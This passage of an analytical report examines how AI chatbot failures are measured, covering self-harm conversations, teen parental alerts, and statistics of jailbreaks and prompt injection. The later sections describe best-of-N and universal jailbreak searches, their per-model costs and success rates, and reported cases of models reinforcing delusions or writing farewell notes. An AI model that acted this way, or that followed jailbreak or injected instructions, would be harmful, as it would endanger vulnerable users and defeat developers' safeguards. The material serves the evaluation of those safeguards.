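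They also think disclosure can displace better regulation, and the coalition fears the same for AI. Politicians can easily require disclosure of a number and then say they have acted.

Simplifying the information may not help. Lenders in the United States must state a loan's annual percentage rate, a single figure meant to make loans comparable, but a borrower cannot tell from that rate whether a long loan is better than a short one. A chatbot's failure rate has similar limits, because a parent choosing a chatbot would also need to know which failures the rate covers and how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions.

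In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2014 book, Ryan Bubb (2015) accepts much of their case against long documents that nobody reads but rejects their presumption against disclosure. He would judge each requirement on evidence, and cites a study in which sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after nutrition labels became compulsory. He also argues that when regulators know what is best for most people, a direct rule will often work better than disclosure. This reasoning favours limits on failures in conversations about suicide, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot that handles them badly, but disclosure for over-refusal, where a novelist and the parent of a 12-year-old may reasonably want different products.

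Supporters of publication can also reply that ordinary customers need not read the figures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their argument to standard information that the law makes companies give to decision-makers, who usually have little expertise. Journalists, researchers, insurers and school purchasing departments could interpret failure rates and pass on a simpler verdict. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews products for families, already does this kind of work. In October 2026 it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Parents can use that verdict without knowing any statistics, though they must still hear about it and act on it.

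## Measuring failures with users in crisis

Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens by testing it, so its verdict is only as reliable as the test. In principle, failure rates should be easier to measure for self-harm than for weapons. Few people in crisis are trying to defeat the safeguards, so the average failure rate across many of them would indicate what the next person can expect. But published failure rates for these conversations range from almost zero to more than half, depending on who measured them and how.

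### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

The estimates that Adler found hard to interpret came from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an automated grader scored it as 91% compliant with the company's desired behaviour, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of that behaviour had become 65% less common in real traffic. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

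These figures describe different sets of conversations. OpenAI chose the test cases because models were likely to fail them. A few weeks later, its card for GPT-5.1 described such cases as typically very long conversations in which older models had already replied badly. The 65% reduction describes ordinary use, but OpenAI gave neither the old rate nor the new one. Poor replies could have fallen from 3% to about 1%, or from 0.3% to about 0.1%.

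Clinicians also compared replies to difficult self-harm conversations. In a sample of 630, they found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. Because the comparison was with GPT-4o, it can't be used to check either of the other results.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. That limits how small a failure rate they can measure. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random, which would make two of them agree about 74% of the time. If a model truly mishandled 2% of conversations, one such clinician would report a failure rate of about 16%, because most of the apparent failures would be good replies that the clinician had misjudged:

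0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.15 ≈ 0.16

A majority vote of three clinicians would still give about 8%. Real disagreements are not random, and clinicians presumably agree more on ordinary cases than on the hard ones OpenAI gave them. But when failures are rare, even a small error rate among the graders can produce more false failures than real ones.

OpenAI's automated scores were also unstable. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day as the estimates, gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 87.4% on conversations about self-harm intent and the October version 93.3%, which would nearly halve the failure rate. When OpenAI scored the same two versions again for the GPT-5.1 card, both got 89.3%. On requests for self-harm instructions, though, the October version scored 8.5 points higher both times. Since the labels refer to the same two releases, the self-harm intent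 scores presumably differed because the test or the grader changed, or by chance.

A week after OpenAI published its estimates, Georgetown Law (2025) released a critique by three former federal consumer-protection officials. They objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problem conversations, explained why it left out categories such as substance abuse, or committed to updating the figures regularly. They also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether the clinicians could influence decisions that affected revenue. They wanted a continuing series of figures with consistent criteria, so that the public could see whether harm was declining. The rescoring supports their point about consistency, because anyone who compared only the October scores would have credited the update with an improvement that the November scores did not show.

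### Why 9% of 1.2 million means nothing

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% of them came to 1.2 million people. The updated model failed 9% of the hard test. Multiplying the two figures gives 108,000, which is not a reliable estimate of how many suicidal people ChatGPT mishandled each week, because the failure rate on a hard test may differ from the rate in ordinary use.

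Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 1.2 million people gives a meaningless number, because the rate comes from conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, and few of those people will have had conversations like them. The 9% is also a share of test conversations, not of people, and some of the 1.2 million may have had ten relevant conversations that week. Finally, a reply could fail the test by falling short of OpenAI's desired behaviour without being dangerous.

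The total could also be higher than 108,000. The 1.2 million includes only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, not those who merely hinted. If each of the 1.2 million had two relevant conversations a week, the chatbot would mishandle 12,000 conversations weekly at a failure rate of 0.5% and 120,000 at 5%. The hard-test score gives no basis for choosing between these rates.

### Finding the conversations

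To replace the 9% with a production rate, a developer has to find the relevant conversations among all the others. In a million messages, if 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts, there are 500 to find. A classifier with 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of the relevant messages, will flag 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,500, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only 31% of the flagged messages are then real cases:

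450 ÷ (450 + 999.5) ≈ 0.31

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote that compares it to testing for a rare disease. A developer that counted flags would report 0.145% of messages as relevant, nearly three times the true share. If it then graded the replies to every flagged message, more than two-thirds of those replies would be to people who were not in crisis, such as novelists and worried friends.

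Reviewers can correct for false alarms by checking a sample of the flags. The 50 missed messages are harder to deal with because they are scattered among almost a million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 messages to find one. They may also be the messages that the chatbot handles worst, since a hint that is too subtle for the classifier may be too subtle for the model. Suppose the chatbot mishandles 2% of the cases that the classifier catches and 20% of those it misses. It would then fail in 9 of the 450 caught cases and 10 of the 50 missed ones, a true failure rate of 3.8%, but a developer that studied only the flagged messages would report 2%.

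YouTube's method of sampling the riskier levels more heavily would work here too. At a 2% failure rate, reviewers would need 5,000 relevant messages to find the roughly 100 failures required for a usable estimate. A simple random sample would need ten million messages to include that many relevant ones. Reviewers who started with the flagged messages would need about 16,000 of them, plus a sample of unflagged messages weighted towards those just below the classifier's threshold. That is a lot of work, but a large developer can do it.

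### Newer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's July 2026 forecast of 20 mental-health violations per 100,000 replies covered all eligible traffic, so OpenAI didn't need to search for relevant conversations first. But the forecast still depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly marked just one good reply in 10,000 as a violation, those mistakes would account for about half of the 20.

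OpenAI's 2025 estimates also don't help to turn the forecast into a residual failure rate. Twenty in 100,000 is 0.02% of replies, but in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If both figures described the same kind of conversation, failures would outnumber the messages that could prompt them. Traffic may have changed since then, and the policy probably also covers a much wider range of cases, including isolated delusions.

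OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on hard tests involving conversations in which a risk of self-harm or violence emerges gradually. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's teen-safety tests. It improved most in the category for eating disorders and the one for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

Anthropic's 94% score for Fable 5.1 with the consumer site's system prompt has a margin of error of 7 points, so the failure rate on that test could be anywhere from close to zero to 13%.

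OpenAI has also released an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that outsiders can run on several companies' models (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, so an overall score would reveal little about how a model handles conversations about suicide unless the tester reported those separately.

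### How strict the grading is

Much of the disagreement between independent tests comes from what they count as a failure. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also listed about ten things a good reply should do, usually by rewriting a language model's draft list. Three other language models judged each final reply against the list, and the majority decided. The median model satisfied 71.4% of the items, weighted by importance, and the best satisfied 88.4%.

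The result that drew most attention was that, in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In the *Time* article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) summarised the research as showing that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

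That summary is easy to misread, because most of these replies did contain a referral of some kind. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations at random and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, while 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18% there was no such route in the final reply, and in 5.5% there was none at any point. Applying those shares to the 35.3% gives three failure rates for the same set of recognised crises:

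| What counts as a failure | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Missing any step towards help that clinicians specified | 35% |
| No route to human help in the final reply | 6% |
| No route to human help anywhere in the conversation | 2% |

A stricter standard would require a reply to meet every item on the list, not just those about getting help. The median model met it in 2.3% of conversations. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether every item is necessary. When Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that included a step towards help they had left out, the models often wrote explanations defending the omission. The paper treats who is right as a clinical question.

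Long replies have an advantage under this kind of grading because they have room for more of the items. The top-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 across all the models. Adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since it takes words to name a crisis line or make a safety plan, but someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

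A test that checks only for harmful text can hide serious failures, because it would pass every blank reply. Rein and colleagues score each blank reply as zero. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of the DistressBench conversations. Its filter fired in 34.2% of the conversations with a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, measured 14 behaviours separately rather than using a single definition of failure. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for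 GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when the user asked for help with a practical task, such as a piece of creative writing or a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply, so a model might urge the user to seek support and still write the note. That reply would pass a test for crisis referrals but fail a test for harmful help. Reporting a separate rate for each test shows this, but leaves no single number to put in an app store.

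Even an apparently simple rule can mislead. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to GPT-5, 100 times each, and found that it answered directly 54.4% of the time. They use this figure in their abstract to compare "enabling or harmful content". But clinicians had sorted the questions by risk, and GPT-5 directly answered all of those in the lowest category and none in the highest, which is largely how one would want it to behave. The cause for concern is the second-highest category, where it directly answered about a third.

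### The app, the API and the age of the account

Many outside testers reach a model through its API, which programmers use to build it into other software. People in crisis usually use the app, which can add its own instructions, filters, crisis banners and memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their models in the app and through the API. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps.

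This seems to conflict with the large improvement Anthropic found when it gave Fable 5.1 the consumer site's system prompt. The two findings may be compatible, because Transluce generalised across several companies and many behaviours, and instructions that greatly improve one model's handling of self-harm could have little effect on other models or behaviours. Still, a regulator should not assume that an API test either overstates or understates what users experience.

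The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* contains the test behind Common Sense Media's verdict. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, used teen accounts in the app. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same ones before and after OpenAI launched the teen mode on 18 August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms.

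The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that testers sent 450 prompts and triggered only two alerts. An alert concerns a child rather than a single message, and no parent would want one for every prompt, so dividing two by 450 to get an alert rate of 0.4% is the wrong calculation.

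The failure rate is better measured per account. The institute received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes testers who discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. If there were 13 accounts and each was an independent trial, we could be 95% confident that the system alerts parents in at most about 21% of such cases.

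The accounts may not have been independent trials, though. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. If so, a single cause would explain every missing alert, and the results would be weak evidence about established accounts. The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how severe a teenager's messages are.

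Both explanations fit the institute's results, in which alerts arrived for old accounts but not for new ones. OpenAI could show which is correct by publishing when the controls became active on each test account. Until then, the test is good evidence that parents of new users could go without alerts, but weak evidence about how often the system fails once it is running. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, so its funding probably doesn't explain such a harsh verdict.

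### Simulated users and real ones

Testers can use simulated users to test every model with the same people, without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply. The failure rates they measure depend on whom they simulate. OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic. But Transluce designed many of the 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so its percentages do not show how often models fail with average users.

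*K-Bench* (2026) tested its simulated patients by comparing their conversations to real conversations between people and chatbots. It reports that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns in which the danger emerges gradually. Simulated patients can resemble real people on average but still be too similar to one another, which would hide the unusual cases where a safeguard fails. *The Average Patient* (2026) demonstrates a way to check for this by comparing simulated patients' answers on depression and anxiety questionnaires, and how much those answers vary, with those of real people who had the same total scores.

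The effect of conversation length is still uncertain. In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on single exchanges. Rein and colleagues do not attribute the gap to models getting worse as a conversation continues, because the longer conversations may have been harder. They also asked clinicians to label the safety of each turn, but the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the team withdrew that analysis.

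Almost all of those conversations had only three user messages. In a separate exercise, trained testers tried to provoke failures from a small Google model in sessions of roughly 40 exchanges, and 18 of the 20 sessions contained at least one violation. The testers' attempts to provoke failures may explain more of the difference from *K-Bench* than the extra length does.

Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with real use most directly. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the mental-health chatbot they studied. On published test sets about suicide and self-harm, they counted between 0.4% and 11.27% of the Ash model's responses as enabling or harmful. One set came from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose testers follow each question with a standard excuse for asking it. These prompts are closer to a mild attack on the safeguards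 than to how most people in crisis write.

The researchers then examined 20,000 conversations with Ash users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model checked every conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three conversations in which the user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, but no such failures in cases of suicide risk. Those three were 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of those that the language model had flagged.

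The gap between 11.27% in the tests and 0.38% in the audit has other causes besides the difference between test users and real ones. Ash ran without its separate classifier in the tests, while the audit covered the whole system. The definition of failure also differed, since a conversation passed the audit if the user received crisis resources, whatever else the chatbot wrote. Psychologists would not have seen any case that both the classifier and the language model missed, so the paper calls its result a lower bound. With three failures among about 790 flagged conversations, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1.1%.

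Despite those limits, the audit is strong evidence that a company can measure one kind of failure on a live service, as long as that failure is narrow enough for reviewers to recognise reliably. An example is when a user discloses suicidal thoughts and is given no way to reach human help.

### What a common protocol would have to fix

A protocol would have to define failure by severity and count each level separately. The worst failures are encouraging suicide or supplying a method. Almost everyone would also count leaving a person at clear risk without any route to help as a failure, but whether a reply fails by omitting one recommended step may be a matter of clinical judgement. A single rate that combined all three would mostly measure the mildest, because it is the most common.

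It would also have to specify whether to grade single replies or whole conversations. In 21% of the multi-turn cases that Rein and colleagues reviewed, the model had earlier offered a way to get help but left it out of its last reply. A grader who read only that reply would count a failure that someone reading the whole conversation might not. Grading whole conversations is closer to what the user experiences and easier for clinicians, who could not agree about the safety of individual turns. A second figure, the share of affected users who had at least one bad conversation, would show whether a few people were getting most of the bad replies.

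The sample should come from the service as people use it, with every safeguard turned on and new accounts included. It must contain some conversations that the classifier did not flag. Developers would need to report results separately for teenagers and for each language with enough data. They would also have to publish how often the chatbot gives a crisis response to people who don't need one, since a developer could otherwise lower its failure rate by replying to every sad message with a hotline number.

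Every company's grader should score the same set of conversations, which independent clinicians have already judged. This would show how often each grader makes mistakes, and each developer could then correct its failure rate for them. When a developer changes its test or grader, it should also run the new version on an older model, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the change for an improvement in safety.

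Privacy makes these failures harder to measure, because reviewers have to read some of the most sensitive things people write. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations whose users had opted in, and had approval from a university ethics board. But people in crisis may be less willing to opt in, or may write differently if they do. Automated graders could do most of the reading, and clinicians could check a small sample after the company removes identifying details.

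Ranking companies by their production failure rates would be unfair even if the rates were measured perfectly, because the companies' users differ. People may confide in a companion app for months but mention their distress to an office assistant only in passing, so the companion app could handle each kind of conversation better and still have the higher failure rate. Comparisons of hospitals have the same problem when some treat sicker patients. A protocol could require both a production rate, to track each service over time, and a score from one independent set of simulated users, to compare the services.

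## Measuring failures under deliberate attack

If a chatbot mishandles 2% of conversations with people in crisis, the next such person faces a risk of roughly 2%. But someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can try again after every refusal, so the failure rate for a single request is a poor guide to whether they will eventually succeed. Their success also depends on how many attempts they can make, how skilled they are, and whether a method that works once will work again.

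### How a small chance grows

Let p be the chance that one attempt gets past a safeguard. The safeguard holds with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, it holds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same odds. That would deter someone typing by hand but not someone who automates the attempts, unless the developer closes their accounts first.

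Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. If testers try 100 harmful requests once each and one succeeds, the single-attempt success rate is 1%. That rate is consistent with every request having a 1% chance, in which case an attacker who tried each one 100 times would get answers to about 63. It is also consistent with one request always succeeding and the other 99 always failing, in which case the same attacker would get an answer to only one.

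Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how the chances vary across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N at each request, the share that have succeeded at least once is approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the total rises slowly. One of the curves in their simulations has an average chance of 9% per attempt. If every request had exactly that chance, 100 attempts would be enough for practically all of them. With the variation in the curve, 100 attempts are enough for only about 74%, and 1,000 for about 89%.

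Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast an attack's success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

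The forecast still treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than forecast, and one who keeps repeating a blocked approach will succeed less often.

### One jailbreak, many requests

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested. His team looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, which consistently produce accurate, harmful help over the many exchanges that a serious project would need, whereas an ordinary failure might produce one bad reply.

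An average success rate cannot describe a safeguard once someone has found a universal jailbreak. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and one works, the attack success rate is 0.01%. But if that one attempt used a universal jailbreak that works on 75% of dangerous requests, then 75% becomes the success rate for the attacker and anyone they share it with.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary failures with universal jailbreaks on four companies' models. Working with FAR.AI, they assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first put each request directly to the models ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave substantial harmful help.

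They then tried 1,500 attack templates that can be applied to any request. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random from a library of 67 mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500. To save money, they first tried each template on eight requests per domain, dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half, and repeated the check on 24 more requests. They tried all 72 requests only with the templates that passed both checks. A template counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

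| Model | Direct requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert templates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one direct request in 360, a failure rate of about 0.3%. Almost half of the expert's templates were universal jailbreaks against Gemini, but none were against Sol. A law that required developers to report only how often their models answer direct harmful requests would have made the two models look equally safe.

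### Attempts, hours and dollars

Developers can report attackers' success rate at several attacker budgets instead of giving a single rate. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra, using attackers that read each answer and adjust their next message.

Gray Swan's tests of Astra used the same approach for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are averages over many scenarios, so they are not enough to predict the rates for more attempts. After 100 attempts, Astra's rate would be about 45% if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but still 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest. Gray Swan also estimated the rates for one and ten attempts, which help show how quickly the rate rises.

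Attackers can make many prompt injection attempts with little effort, because one planted message may reach thousands of people's agents. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If 1,000 agents read a planted message and each had an independent 0.21% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 88%. The developer also cannot stop the attacker by banning the account whose agent obeyed, because that account belongs to the victim.

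The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to Davies, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for some other harmful content took ten minutes. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak. Davies attributes the longer times to engineering work on safeguards, so a developer cannot assume its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

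Hours are easy to understand, and a search that takes many hours might make an attacker give up. But the time depends on who is searching, what tools they have, what they already know about the model, and luck. If the seven hours came from a single search, and searches succeed at random at a steady rate, the true average could be anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven days. An institute could narrow this range by having several teams search separately, though few organisations have enough experts.

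Timm and colleagues express the effort in dollars. To get the $58 and $278 in the table, they divided the cost of running the random templates by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They also made a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who stops after finding one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × templates tried before one works × attempts per template

This method counts near-identical jailbreaks as little more than one, because ten variations are easier to find than ten separate ideas. It also includes the effort of confirming that a template works reliably.

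The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on the method used. For cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, puts the cost at $24, while a more elaborate estimate in the full report puts it at $206. If the attacker skips the cheap first check on eight requests, the typical cost for Gemini rises from $393 to about $3,300. But under every set of assumptions FAR.AI tried, Grok remained the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and the other two cost far more. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the dollar figures. Those figures also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, because they assume the attacker already has them.

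Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and addressed the request, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Shah's objection is a good reason not to treat $278 as the price of a working weapon, but it does not explain why the same templates failed against two competitors' models.

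### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must validly measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. In the paper's medical analogy, nobody would judge two treatments by comparing two-year survival on one with three-year survival on the other.

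Researchers testing chatbots have made the mistake of comparing attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. In one comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 replies from a Llama 2 model to each of 160 unmodified requests. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with a published rate of 31% for single replies. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had scored 88%, although with a different grader. Much of an attack's apparent power can therefore come from repetition, and a developer could make its safeguards look several times better just by allowing fewer attempts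 in its tests.

The score also depends on which requests are used. Those same 160 requests were supposed to be harmful, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about politics. A model that properly answered harmless requests would have scored worse for it.

A grader's mistakes can also create a false difference between two systems, even if the grader is equally accurate overall on both. The expected measurement is

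measured rate = share of real successes caught × true rate + share of failed attacks wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the grader caught 90% of the successful attacks on the first system and counted 30% of the failed ones as successes, but caught 76% and miscounted 16% on the second.

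FAR.AI's comparison avoids many of these problems because it used the same requests, templates and grader for every model. Staff also checked the grader by labelling 600 replies by hand. It had missed about 25% of the successful attacks on Gemini and 23% of those on Grok 4.3, an earlier version, so its errors probably didn't distort the comparison between Google's and SpaceXAI's models much. Staff found no successful attacks among 200 replies from older Claude and GPT models. This is encouraging about those models, but it means the check can't be used to estimate how often the grader would miss a successful attack on them.

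Over-refusal is missing from the comparison, even though Fable 5's system blocked every one of the direct requests before the model wrote anything.

The length of an attack can also change how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations. The models ranked differently on the two tests. A developer that reported only one kind of test could pick the one that suited its model.

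### Attacks built to beat the older model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. But the prompts originated as attacks on earlier GPT models, so the comparison favours Astra.

Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on 10% of all possible attacks, independently of the other. If testers compare them using only attacks that beat the older model, the older model will fail on every attack and the newer one on only 10%. The newer model will appear ten times better even though the two are equally robust. OpenAI's cybersecurity test is biased in the same direction, though less severely, since Sol still refused most of the prompts. The attacker program that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training does not remove this bias,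 because it also wrote its prompts to defeat older models.

Gray Swan's result is better evidence that Astra is more robust. Its attacks came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so they should not have favoured one over the other in this way. The attack success rate still fell by a factor of about three. A fairer test of jailbreaks would have the same attackers search for new attacks against each model separately, with the same budget, and compare how many they found.

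### What a clean result rules out

Sometimes testers find no failures at all. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is then the one at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were that high, another thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

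The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the safeguard will face. A thousand prompts based on only 20 ideas may provide little more evidence than 20 tests, so a failure rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates in its tests of Fable 5 and Sol, so such jailbreaks probably make up no more than about 0.3% of the templates its program could have generated. But there are more than 100 million valid combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

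The $14,200 minimum cost comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues give that figure for both models in every domain, and also for Grok and Gemini in biology, where they found no universal jailbreaks either. The figure reflects the size of the test, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol.

Another possible weakness of the biology results is that the grader missed a third of the real successes in that domain when FAR.AI checked it. If it missed that share for every template, a template that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must have varied, because ten expert templates met that threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Developers seem to guard biology more closely than most other subjects, since all four systems blocked at least 80% of direct biology requests before the model began to answer.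 Stronger safeguards probably explain most of the clean results, but the grader may have missed some jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which it considers more expensive but particularly effective against the best-defended systems. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress against Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days in June 2026. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, after Anthropic had added a new classifier, so its clean result could reflect better safeguards, a weaker form of attack or both. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and warns that meeting it does not prove a model is secure.

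### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A developer might want to know about failures that happen once in a million requests without running millions of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, found a way to use tests in which nothing went wrong. Even when a model refuses a request, there is usually some small probability that it would have answered. The researchers estimate that probability p for each test request and turn it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with the risk. Among the riskiest requests, the share S that exceed a given score tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

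log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be.

In tests that used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but too rough to compare two similar models. The forecasts also assume that attackers do not adapt and that their requests come from the same source as the test requests.

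Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the method can underestimate failures when the test set is not representative. They used it to forecast how likely models were to begin their replies to real users' toxic prompts with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. One reason such forecasts fail is that a small test set lacks rare kinds of input that occur in real use.

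One proposal is to train models so that the forecasts become more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This is promising for accidents and ordinary misuse. Deliberate attacks are harder to forecast, because a new jailbreak is often the kind of input that the test set lacked, and a forecast based on old attacks can't rule out that someone will invent a better one.

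### How soon a figure goes stale

A figure for robustness under attack can become outdated within weeks. Timm and colleagues began testing four companies' flagship models in the last days of June 2026, and two weeks later three of those models had newer versions. The newer versions were not always more robust. Grok 4.5 withstood the ten biology templates that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

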